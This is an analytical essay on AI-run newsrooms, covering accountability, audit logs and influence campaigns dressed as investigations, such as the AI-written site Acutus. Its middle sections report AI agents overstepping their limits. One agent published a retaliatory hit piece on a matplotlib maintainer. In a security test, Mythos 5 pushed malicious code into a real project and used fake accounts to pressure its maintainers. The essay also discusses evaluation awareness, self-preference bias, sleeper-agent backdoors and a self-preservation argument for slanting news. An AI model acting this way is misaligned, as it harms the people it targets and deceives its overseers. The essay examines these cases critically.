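An AI-run newsroom has few or no staff to resist an order. If a model refuses an instruction or acts against it, the publisher can usually try another model without explaining why. Defenders of such newsrooms can reply that software leaves better records than an editor's conversations with an owner. For example, logs can show which documents an agent read and rejected.

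Several outlets already publish some of their records. Merket puts RuntimeWire's operating statistics on its website and publicises its failures as well as its successes. The Dissent promises to show who wrote and reviewed each story and what it was based on. Ingram thinks naming the agents also makes it easier to notice when one behaves differently from the rest. At Redazione Zero, a final AI editor writes an editorial explaining each day's choices.

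Such records are useful but easy to overrate. An agent's explanation of why it chose a story is also model output, and it may not describe what produced the choice. A charter may not be the full prompt either, because a publisher could add a private instruction to avoid one advertiser. In The Stochastic Parrot's *The Gate Rejected 125 Rounds This Week* (2026), an AI-run site disclosed that its checks had rejected 125 of 354 rounds of work in a week, and that four of those rejections included notes. That is more than most human newspapers disclose, but without reasons for the other 121, an outsider cannot tell whether the checks removed errors or inconvenient facts.

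Useful logs also exist only if somebody builds them. In Kraishan and colleagues' experiment, LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGPT kept no record of the sources they consulted but did not cite, which the researchers had set out to study. A publisher who chose one of these designs for convenience could be unable to say what its agents had rejected.

With complete records, an investigator could rerun a day in an AI-run newsroom, which is impossible in a human one. They would give the agents the same documents, remove one suspicious instruction and see whether the missing story appeared. They would need access to the old version of the model, which its developer would have to keep available, and they would need to repeat the run many times because models can give different answers to the same prompt. The result would still be stronger evidence than an editor's memory of a conversation.

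But the owner under suspicion usually controls the records, and can delete prompts, publish incomplete ones or refuse to release any. An employee can leak an order without the owner's permission. Staff are therefore better at alerting the public to a possible slant, though logs are better evidence of its cause once an independent investigator has access to them. An AI-run newsroom could partly replace the warning that staff provide by giving an outsider continuous access to its prompts and logs and the right to publish what they find.

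### Who is answerable

Sorrentino and colleagues divide editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome. In a traditional newsroom, the editor who approves a story usually has to answer for it, but an AI-run newsroom can separate approval from responsibility. Salmeri openly accepts this, telling Kahn that the system makes the decisions and he bears the consequences. Merket likewise says that if a RuntimeWire story is wrong or unfair, fixing it is his problem.

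Software is not a legal person, so a human or a company has to be responsible. The publisher is the obvious choice because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and decided how much to check. Neither founder can retrain the models he uses, but each can replace a model, narrow what it covers or stop publishing. When an error comes from a model's training, the developer partly caused it, but the publisher still chose to publish the result.

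RuntimeWire costs about $100 a day to run, or less than $5 an article at its early rate of about 21 articles a day. Merket once managed the whole site by text message from a camping trip and published more than 80 articles that week. One person can take responsibility for that many articles, but is unlikely to know each subject well enough to notice what the agents left out.

Some outlets make the responsible person hard to find. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The newspaper without journalists* describes We-News, an Italian site with AI-generated articles, images and bylines. A story about Corsico, an inland town near Milan, appeared under the name of its supposed local news writer, "Luca Moretti", with a view of the sea as its illustration. Italy's Order of Journalists and the journalists' union FNSI want the site shut down. *Anche a Ferrara la giornalista virtuale che firma le notizie* (2026) reports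 that the union also complained to the communications regulator about "Martina Fogli", the supposed Ferrara correspondent of a site without human journalists. A reader who wrote to either name to complain might not reach anyone who had made an editorial decision.

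## Do AI agents have aims of their own that could bend the news?

An AI-run newsroom can mislead readers because of its publisher's instructions or its model's training. It could also mislead them because an agent has adopted an aim that nobody gave it. No one has documented this at a news outlet, so the evidence comes from agents doing other work. In the case closest to publishing, a coding agent wrote and posted an attack on a man who had rejected its code.

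### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an AI model its own accounts and leave it to work alone. Willison (2026) recounts that it was responding to a task the project had labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the agent's submission because the task was open only to human contributors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had created the task to help new programmers learn, and had spent longer preparing it than writing the code would have taken him.

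The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that it had written about Shambaugh after researching him. The post accused him of hypocrisy and of shutting AI agents out of open-source software, and claimed to know his motives. According to Cyber Magazine's *MJ RATHBUN* (2026), the agent wrote that its contribution had threatened him by making him wonder what his own work was worth. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online. The apology came within 59 hours of the code request.

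The post persuaded some of its readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to the agent's post instead of to his own account or the full discussion. His estimate is informal and he was the post's target, but he had little reason to exaggerate how many people sided against him.

Ars Technica, an American technology site, then covered the dispute using quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot made them up because his blog blocks AI tools from reading it. A reporter's failure to check the quotations would be enough to explain this second falsehood. Anyone who suspects that an agent had a motive for a false story should first rule out such carelessness.

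The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in a later post, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator called the project a social experiment and said the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It also had instructions to run a website and blog frequently about its work. The operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

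The operator also released the agent's "soul" file, a text document that OpenClaw uses to define an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". Nothing in it called for retaliation. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

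### Who gave the agent its goal

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent produced long posts, one after another, faster than a person could have researched and written them. That speed is strong evidence that software wrote the text, but it is little help in determining whether somebody had asked for it.

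In judging whether the operator ordered the attack, Shambaugh relies partly on the operator's denial and the soul file. But an operator who had ordered it would also have had reason to deny it, and could have edited the file before releasing it. The agent's blog carried a matching copy, but the operator could post there too. In the operator's favour, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. The 75% figure is a reasonable personal estimate, but nobody else can check it without the messages between the operator and the agent.

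Even if the operator told the truth, the attack may have served an assigned goal. The agent's job was to get code into scientific projects and blog about it, and it used its blog to pressure someone who had refused its code. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", the agent took a careless instruction to an extreme. If the agent added the line itself and then acted on it, it had acquired an aim that no one gave it. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote part of the file and the agent revised it.

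The attack is also hard to attribute to a trained leaning. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. An investigator would need to know which model was running at the time and whether it behaved the same way with a different soul file.

Some AI-run newsrooms have a similar arrangement. An editor-in-chief agent that writes its own policy, as at RCTV, has a publishing tool and may have an owner who seldom intervenes. If the owner told it to defend the site's reputation, the agent might investigate a reader who complained and publish an article about them. The owner would have chosen the aim but might not learn about the article until after it was published.

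### Fake accounts in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a more persistent deception in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

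In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that it then created fake accounts to press a maintainer into accepting the code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent used another invented person to vouch for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how, when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and tried to add the harmful code again. The project never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

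AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the task it was given. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A mistake in some of the instructions had put the intended route off limits, which made the exercise very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

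Anthropic later replayed the most serious run many times without real internet access. Its researchers started from different points and sometimes edited the record that the model was continuing from. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| Where the replay began | What Anthropic changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Added a note to the model's reasoning that real people might come to harm | Began the attack in 13% |
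| Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Made clear that the developers were real | Stopped by itself in 5% |

A reminder about harm made a large difference before the agent had committed itself and almost none afterwards. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum". If newsroom agents behave the same way, asking them to consider possible harm before they start a story would work better than adding a warning when the draft is nearly finished. Nobody has tested this on news stories, and the replays all came from one unusual run.

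AISI found that when Mythos 5 justified its actions, it often gave mistaken reasons for thinking that its target was part of the simulation, but never for thinking that the target was real. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so AISI suspects "motivated reasoning", though it would need information about the model's training to confirm this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies.

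Slant can be hard to detect by reading an agent's reasoning. An agent trying to finish an article could wrongly write that a critic had been given enough time to reply, or that two copies of a press release were separate sources. An auditor would find a plausible explanation in the log for each decision, and would have to compare many of them to see whether the mistakes all helped the agent to publish.

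In another test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October 2026, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny. Newspapers also take tips through online forms, so an agent that wanted a story in the news might not need to control an outlet, because it could send false evidence to one.

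### Whether models favour their makers

An agent could slant coverage of AI companies without planning to, because its model tends to prefer its developer's products or its own writing. Researchers have measured both tendencies, although mostly in older models and outside journalism.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test chatbots from five companies for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One was brand bias, such as rating the developer's chatbot above its competitors. The paper concluded that some models were designed to favour their developers' products. The chatbots' answers can't show that the favouritism was designed, since a model might also have learned it from company publicity in its training text. Either way, a newsroom's article comparing chatbots could favour the company that made the model writing it.

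*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested models on summaries of news articles. GPT-4 correctly picked its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also gave their own summaries higher scores than human judges thought they deserved. Training models to recognise their own writing better made this preference stronger, which suggests that recognition helps cause it. A newsroom that uses one model both to write and to score articles might therefore reject a freelance reporter's article in favour of a machine-written one of the same quality.

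AI models may prefer AI-written text in general. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between products, research papers and films using descriptions written by people or by AI. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. If newsroom agents share this preference, companies that write their press releases with AI would have an advantage over campaigners who write their own.

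These experiments are good evidence that training gives models leanings, but they are not enough to predict how a current model would cover a lawsuit against the company that made it. None of them asked a model to decide whether to publish a damaging story about its developer, and a preference for familiar prose is very different from a wish to see AI companies prosper.

### Why an agent might want influence over the news

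The argument that agents would seek influence over the news builds on an older idea about AI systems with goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that systems with very different goals would still have reasons to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged, because each of these makes almost any goal easier to reach. Applied to news, the reasoning runs as follows:

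1. An agent has an aim that will take months or years to achieve.
2. It is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its money and keeps the same aim.
3. Lawmakers can require its shutdown, its developer can retrain it, and a rival company's model can replace it.
4. News coverage affects what lawmakers, customers and voters do.
5. The agent therefore has a reason to influence coverage of AI rules, its developer and its developer's rivals.

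The argument predicts some kinds of slant better than others. An agent that needs to stay in operation has a clear reason to oppose a shutdown rule and to play down a rival's better model. Whether it would favour its own developer is harder to predict, because the developer's success may keep the model in use, but the developer is also best placed to change the agent's aims.

The first step is the weakest, because an agent whose only aim is to finish today's article has no stake in a law that takes effect next year. Mythos 5 stopped pressing the maintainers once it had used up the amount of text it was allowed to process. But newsroom agents can have more continuity. According to MJ Rathbun's soul file, the agent started each session fresh and its files were its memory, so an aim written in the soul file could last as long as the file did. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages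 and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, even though each was on a separate run.

The risk of getting caught may also outweigh an agent's reason to slant the news. Suppose a bill with a 50% chance of passing would force an outlet to shut down its agent. Slanted coverage would reduce that chance to 49%, but the publisher will replace the agent if it discovers the slant. The agent's chance of surviving is 0.50 if it reports fairly and 0.51 × (1 − d) if it slants the news, where d is the chance of discovery. Slanting helps the agent only if d is below about 2%. If the outlet were influential enough to lower the bill's chances by five percentage points, slanting would help the agent if d were below about 9%.

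Even occasional audits could therefore deter an agent that weighed its options this way, especially at a small outlet. But the AISI incident is a reason not to depend on deterrence. Mythos 5 kept going after an outsider had publicly exposed its code, when a careful schemer would probably have stopped.

After a rule kept AI agents out of a task, the agent MJ Rathbun published criticism of the rule and of the person who enforced it. Of these cases, this is the closest to an agent using a publication to influence rules about AI. However, the agent may simply have been trying to get its code accepted, and one angry post is very different from months of quietly choosing which stories about AI to run.

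People also created the conditions for both incidents. MJ Rathbun had combative instructions, and Mythos 5 had been told to break into a network. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote about a set of earlier incidents and argued that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is a fair objection to applying the AISI results directly to newsrooms. It applies less to the matplotlib case, where the agent's job was to fix bugs, and which Anthropic calls a "real-world warning sign".

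Bot Mutiny reports that none of the newer Anthropic models tested, which included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, started the attack in more than 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. AISI says the newer models also said more often that they thought they were in a test, so it cannot tell whether they have become better behaved or more aware of being watched. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), examines Anthropic's figures for the still newer Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

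The improvement does not extend to every new model either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. These attempts took place in a simulation with the anti-hacking filters switched off. A publisher should therefore not assume that the latest model will be the safest. A good test score is also weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

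### A loyalty planted by a person

Someone who wanted to influence many outlets at once could try to train a hidden loyalty into a model the outlets share. A hidden loyalty is a deliberate tendency to favour a particular person or organisation, concealed from the model's users. The developer might do this as company policy, or an employee might do it without the company's knowledge. In either case a human would be capturing the outlets, although an outlet using the model would see only what looked like a leaning produced by training.

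No news outlet is known to have used a model with a hidden loyalty, but researchers have demonstrated parts of the method for training one. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A similar trigger in a news model could be a politician's name or the month before an election. The model would then pass tests that a publisher ran at other times or on other subjects.

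The chance of finding such a loyalty depends heavily on how much access investigators have to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Most publishers that rent a model from an AI company have only the fourth team's level of access.

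In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's prompt without permission. A prompt is much easier to alter and correct than a model's training, and users noticed the change quickly because the answers were so strange. If a loyalty only made a model pass over certain documents, users would see nothing strange in its answers.

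A planted loyalty would appeal to a captor because it could be cheaper than bribing each outlet. Silencing the twelve outlets in Besley and Prat's model took twelve payments, while planting a loyalty might take the cooperation of one engineer, and no owner or editor would know about it. But if any one outlet noticed the bias, the whole scheme could fail. If each of twelve outlets had an independent 5% chance per year of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice within a year would be about 46%. That chance would be higher if publishers compared their results and lower if they assumed their model was neutral.

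### Which kind of goal the evidence supports

The evidence is by far the strongest for goals that people assign to agents. People already give newsroom agents politically slanted instructions, and the AISI incident suggests that an agent may pursue an ordinary task in ways its principal never approved. For example, an agent asked only to attract more readers could publish an article smearing a competitor. The publisher would benefit from the article and be responsible for it, even though nobody at the outlet had wanted it.

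AI models acquire leanings in training, but the effect of these leanings on coverage of AI is unknown. They are probably a more common risk than scheming agents, because they can bias coverage without any planning and affect every outlet that uses the model. They are also easy to study, because researchers can swap company names in test documents without any newsroom's permission.

The evidence that agents have self-directed goals is much weaker. MJ Rathbun is the best candidate, but the case depends on an anonymous operator's word, and Mythos 5 was working on a task people had given it. Neither agent is known to have sought lasting control over what the public reads. A dated record of who made each change to MJ Rathbun's soul file could have shown whether the operator or the agent wrote "Don't stand down". A newsroom that lets its agents edit their own instructions could keep such a record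 at almost no cost.

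## How influence campaigns present themselves as investigations

Investigative framing means presenting advocacy as the result of independent reporting. A principal with a political aim may gain more by having newsroom agents write articles that look like investigations than by having them write openly one-sided opinion pieces. An investigation implies that somebody has gathered evidence, has no stake in the outcome and is telling the public something it needs to know. Readers who would discount a lobbyist's press release have less reason to discount what seems to be a reporter's finding.

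Presenting a campaign as an investigation also makes hostile questions seem normal. If a lobbyist wrote to a critic's customers to ask whether they would keep doing business with the critic, most would recognise an attempt to damage the critic's income. The same letter from a reporter looks like a routine inquiry. If the customers ignore it, the reporter can present their silence as though it were a finding.

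Presenting a campaign as news can also bring a legal advantage, because American campaign finance rules exempt news media. CJR (2024) found that the operators of a site that resembled local news and promoted Democratic candidates for lower offices had sought this exemption. The practice is more common among conservative groups, but it has spread across the political spectrum.

### What the Acutus site contained

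The Wire by Acutus, which Johnston exposed in April 2026, is an unusually well-documented AI-run example. It launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects including AI policy, Senate races, pharmacy reform and nuclear energy. The site advertised "independent reporting" but named no editors, reporters or owners.

Johnston began looking into the site after Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received the email about the Tennessee AI bill. The sender, "Michael Chen", offered only a written interview, and Johnston found nobody of that name publicly connected with the site. Chen had also written in February to PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, about "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to the group's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

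Johnston ran all 94 articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written. Such programs make mistakes, but probably not enough to matter here. If people had written every article and Pangram wrongly flagged one in twenty, it would have flagged about five instead of 91.

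The site's code is better evidence. Every visitor's browser downloaded parts of a private editing system, including a form where an operator could enter background for the AI and suggest questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. A button labelled "Generate Story Draft" then produced the article. Other parts of the code referred to a "reporter agent" that submitted interviews for review. Chen was therefore almost certainly an AI agent, though the code doesn't show whether a person chose its targets or approved each email.

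A public address on the site also returned the internal record of every story. An AI reviewer checked drafts for style, accurate quotation and sourcing, and proposed corrections that someone, presumably a human operator, then dealt with. The median time between resolving a story's first issue and its last was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds later. The operators may have read the drafts beforehand, so these figures may understate the attention each article received. But the reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 stories was still "needs_revision" when the site published them. Some of those verdicts may have been out of date because somebody had fixed the problems without running the check again.

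One article shows how far Acutus took a reporter's licence to ask questions. John Sherman, a longtime broadcast journalist who campaigns for AI safety, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. The remark was a legitimate subject for a news story. But Acutus also named every client listed by Sherman's video production firm, which had nothing to do with the podcast. It wrote that it had asked each client whether it intended to keep working with him. None agreed to comment, though the article reported that one had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. The article also named an adviser to Sherman's nonprofit and wrote that she "did not denounce the calls for violence".

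The only evidence that Acutus contacted the clients is its own article. If it did, Sherman could have lost work because of the messages even if nobody read the story. A site's audience size is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do to the people it writes about.

### The parts of the method

A neutral name gives readers no hint that a site has an interest in what it reports. "The Wire" suggests a news agency, and the South Florida Standard, another AI-driven site, sounded like a regional newspaper. *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (Payne, 2026) describes the search for the Standard's operators and how easily the people behind such sites can stay hidden.

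An outlet may have a client that its articles don't mention. On 24 January, Acutus published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for American insurers. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, had pushed for a law reforming these companies, which President Trump signed ten days later. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but Johnston found "PhRMA statements" in its internal list of sources. PhRMA could have made the same case in an opinion piece under its own name, and readers would have known who stood to gain.

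A fair request for comment gives its recipient a chance to correct the facts before the reporter reaches a conclusion. But Chen's email to Calvin already contained the full headline. The recipient of such an email can either reply, which gives the article a quotation without changing its conclusion, or stay silent and look evasive. An agent can easily send hundreds of these requests, while each recipient has to spend time deciding how to respond.

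Real experts lend the articles credibility. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave his views for an article on hiring people for their skills. He then shared it on LinkedIn, describing Acutus as the work of "a number of independent journalists". The article appeared eight days before a bill on skills-based hiring by federal contractors headed to the House floor. Nothing suggests that Fuller said anything he did not believe. An expert's honest answer can still serve a campaign, because the people running it choose the question and where the answer appears. Acutus also seems to have copied many quotations from material already on the web.

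Acutus attributed other quotations to unnamed Republican Senate staffers, operatives and strategists, some "close to Senate leadership". According to Johnston, their remarks neatly suited whichever interest the article favoured. Newspapers use unnamed sources too, but an editor normally knows who they are and stakes the paper's reputation on them. Acutus had no named editor to do so. Its editing system could extract quotations from "research notes", so an operator might have typed in remarks from a real staffer or a client, or made them up.

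Finally, Acutus offered its articles free to any publisher through a news feed and under a Creative Commons licence that allowed republication. If a short-staffed local paper had reprinted one, its readers would have seen the article under a name they trusted. The site also carried files for the crawlers that collect text for AI systems. Neither form of distribution seems to have achieved much, as Johnston's Google searches found almost nothing about Acutus beyond its own site.

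### Who was behind Acutus

The code shows how Acutus produced its articles but not who paid for them. Johnston's case about the owner begins with Patrick Hynes, president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or shared two of them. Hynes also appeared in an Acutus article, praising the housing policy of New Hampshire's governor in terms that suited a home builders' association on Novus's client list.

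The same list includes PhRMA and Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. About 15% of Acutus's articles were about AI, and these tended to repeat the super PAC's arguments against regulation.

| Claim | Main evidence | What is missing |
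|---|---|---|
| AI produced most of the articles | Site code, internal records and Pangram | Very little |
| Novus ran the site | Hynes's posts and the overlap between articles and clients | A registration, contract or payment |
| Leading the Future paid for articles | Novus's work for Targeted Victory | A record of what that work was |
| OpenAI paid for articles | Its president's donations to Leading the Future | Any payment by the company |

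Hynes's posts are good evidence of some connection between Novus and the site, because so few other people had noticed the site. But they are equally consistent with Novus being the site's owner, a client or an occasional contributor. The overlap between the articles' subjects and Novus's clients is weaker evidence than it looks, because many Republican firms might represent drug companies, builders and energy producers, and the articles would probably match some clients on any such firm's list. Comparing the articles with the client lists of ten similar firms would show whether Novus's matched unusually well.

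Johnston also had reasons to want to find a link to OpenAI. Model Republic, which published the investigation, belongs to The Midas Project, a nonprofit that Johnston founded and runs. By its own account, The Midas Project planned public campaigns to call out companies that were falling behind on AI safety, and an early funding application lists a petition against OpenAI among the group's achievements. Johnston also writes in the Acutus article that an anonymous account connected to the same political network had targeted him. These interests are a reason for caution about the article's inferences, but not about the contents of the site's code, which anyone could inspect.

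Leading the Future's reply supports part of what Johnston inferred. The newsletter Obsolete quotes the super PAC as saying that it had not known about the platform or used it, but that a "third-party vendor" apparently had. The super PAC said it had ended the vendor's engagement, but did not name the vendor or say which articles the vendor had ordered. Obsolete goes further than this statement, writing that Johnston caught Build American AI, the super PAC's sister organisation, paying the contractor. Novus, Hynes and Targeted Victory do not appear to have replied publicly.

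OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it had given no money to super PACs and did not direct Leading the Future. It described the support of its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna as personal. It also criticised astroturfing, which means hiding a campaign's sponsor so that the campaign seems to come from ordinary citizens. The statement did not mention Acutus.

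Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message from May in which Nathan Leamer, an ally of the super PAC who runs Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company paid. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans, who have given Leading the Future $25 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given the same amount, so proof that the super PAC had paid for Acutus articles would still not identify OpenAI as the source of the money.

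Days after OpenAI's statement, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Both organisations may supervise their contractors badly, or may prefer not to know what the contractors do. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* observes that layers of consultants and committees let funders deny knowledge, sometimes truthfully. What the funders knew affects how much blame they deserve, but the articles misled readers either way.

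Acutus stopped publishing after the exposure, although its site was still online in August 2026. Several outlets repeated Johnston's findings, including Tom's Hardware in *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. They relied on the same investigation, so they add little independent confirmation. Futurism judged that the links to OpenAI were "not a smoking gun".

### Restoration News and Metric Media

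An influence campaign can present itself as an investigation without using AI or hiding its owner. Restoration News, an American site that began publishing in 2023, employs human writers, names them and calls itself the news source for the "America First movement". CJR's *Inside Restoration News, a Political Nonprofit's 'Newsroom'* (2026) reports that the site's funder is Restoration of America, a conservative nonprofit that brought in more than $75 million in 2024 and spent $2 million of it on the site. Richard Uihlein, who owns the shipping-supply company Uline, is the main funder of the nonprofit's political action committee.

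The site's writers do some real investigative work. They request public records, and when a Virginia school board member failed to comply with one request, the site sued and won. But several of the people they wrote about told CJR's researchers that nobody had contacted them before publication. One was Omekongo Dibinga, a motivational speaker who lost a booking at a Virginia Beach school after complaints about his political posts. Victoria Manning, who wrote the article, was on the city's school board at the time and did not disclose this. According to Dibinga, the school's principal blamed board members for the cancellation, so Manning may have been reporting on a decision by her colleagues.

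Restoration News also runs a website that profiles more than a hundred military personnel whom it considers too interested in "woke politics". A banner on the site claimed that the organisation's work had led the Senate to stop the promotions of six senior officers. CJR found that a senator had temporarily blocked only one of the six, and that the Senate later confirmed all of them. The blocked officer's paper on diversity had been on the website for at least a week when the senator objected to his views. The website may have prompted the objection, but the senator could have found the paper elsewhere.

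The site describes its purpose differently to different audiences. It told CJR's researchers that it "simply reports on the legitimate stories the Left refuses to cover". Its donations page tells supporters, "We are waging a Permanent Campaign to defeat the radical Left". A news organisation can have strong political views and still report honestly, but one that promises its donors victory has a reason not to publish anything that helps the other side.

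Restoration News reaches some readers through Metric Media, a network of more than a thousand American sites. CJR describes these as pink slime sites, which look like independent local newspapers but serve an undisclosed political or commercial interest. They often cite Restoration News, so readers can find claims from an openly partisan publisher in what seems to be their local paper. Restoration News and Metric Media also share a lawyer. The Restoration of America committee paid almost $2 million to two organisations associated with Metric Media's stakeholders in 2021 and 2022, but Restoration News did not yet exist, so the payments are not evidence that anyone bought the citations.

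Human reporting of this kind is expensive. The $2 million that Restoration News received in 2024 would cover RuntimeWire's running costs of $100 a day for about 55 years. Some of that money paid for work that agents cannot easily do, such as going to a protest or building a source's trust over months. But a group that wanted only the appearance of an investigation could now get it for a few thousand dollars.

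### Invented investigators

Some campaigns invent both the finding and the investigator. In August 2023, a man calling himself Mohammed Al-Alawi, supposedly an Egyptian investigative journalist, claimed in an online video that the Ukrainian president's mother-in-law had bought a luxury villa on the Red Sea. Fact-checkers found no earlier trace of such a journalist. Similar accusations also come from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group, launched in Russia in 2021. It presents itself as a human rights organisation and publishes allegations against Western and Ukrainian officials as the results of its own inquiries.

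An invented investigator has no career to lose and never has to answer a follow-up question. An invented institution lasts longer than a single persona because it can build an archive of reports that cite one another. AI makes both easier to create, since one operator can produce the investigator's face, voice and past articles in an afternoon.

CopyCop, a Russian network of AI-written sites, combines such material with names that sound like those of real newspapers. During the American election campaign, the security company Recorded Future (2024) linked several sites to the network, including one with "houstonpost" in its address. The real Houston Post closed in 1995. Recorded Future (2025) later found that CopyCop runs versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines, without the usual restrictions on what they will write. This means that no AI company can stop it by closing an account.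 A site that uses a commercial model through the provider's service can lose access if it breaks the provider's rules. OpenAI, for example, prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, although nobody has established which model Acutus used.

Recorded Future also reports that CopyCop's stories regularly attract high engagement from real users, with help from pro-Russian influencers and "so-called 'journalists'". Acutus wrote in a similar way but attracted almost nobody. This suggests that the reach of a false investigation depends more on having people who will spread it than on how well it imitates a real one. Engagement is a poor measure of belief, though, because people also share stories to mock them.

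### Telling an investigation from a campaign

A partisan can carry out a real investigation, and many good stories start with a source who wants to hurt an opponent. A writer's motive is therefore a reason to check the work, but not to reject it. Five tests are more informative than motive: whether others can check the evidence, whether the people accused had a fair chance to reply, whether the outlet corrects mistakes, whether it names its funders, and whether all its targets are on one side. These tests apply to Johnston's investigation as well as to Acutus and Restoration News.

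Johnston provides the best evidence. He gave the public web address that returned Acutus's records, so any reader could have counted the 42 stories marked for revision, though readers could not check the claim about funding in the same way. Restoration News sometimes relies on public records that others can request, but its claim about the six officers was false. Acutus gave readers unnamed sources and copied quotations, and it made its most useful evidence public by accident.

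The right of reply is easy to imitate. Acutus contacted Calvin and PauseAI, and says it contacted Sherman's clients. Counting requests for comment would therefore make it look more careful than Restoration News. A fair request puts the actual allegations to the person accused, leaves enough time for an answer, and allows the answer to change the story. Chen's request failed that standard because the headline was already finished. Restoration News often made no request, although in one January story Manning approached two opponents of a conservative student club and printed their hostile answers.

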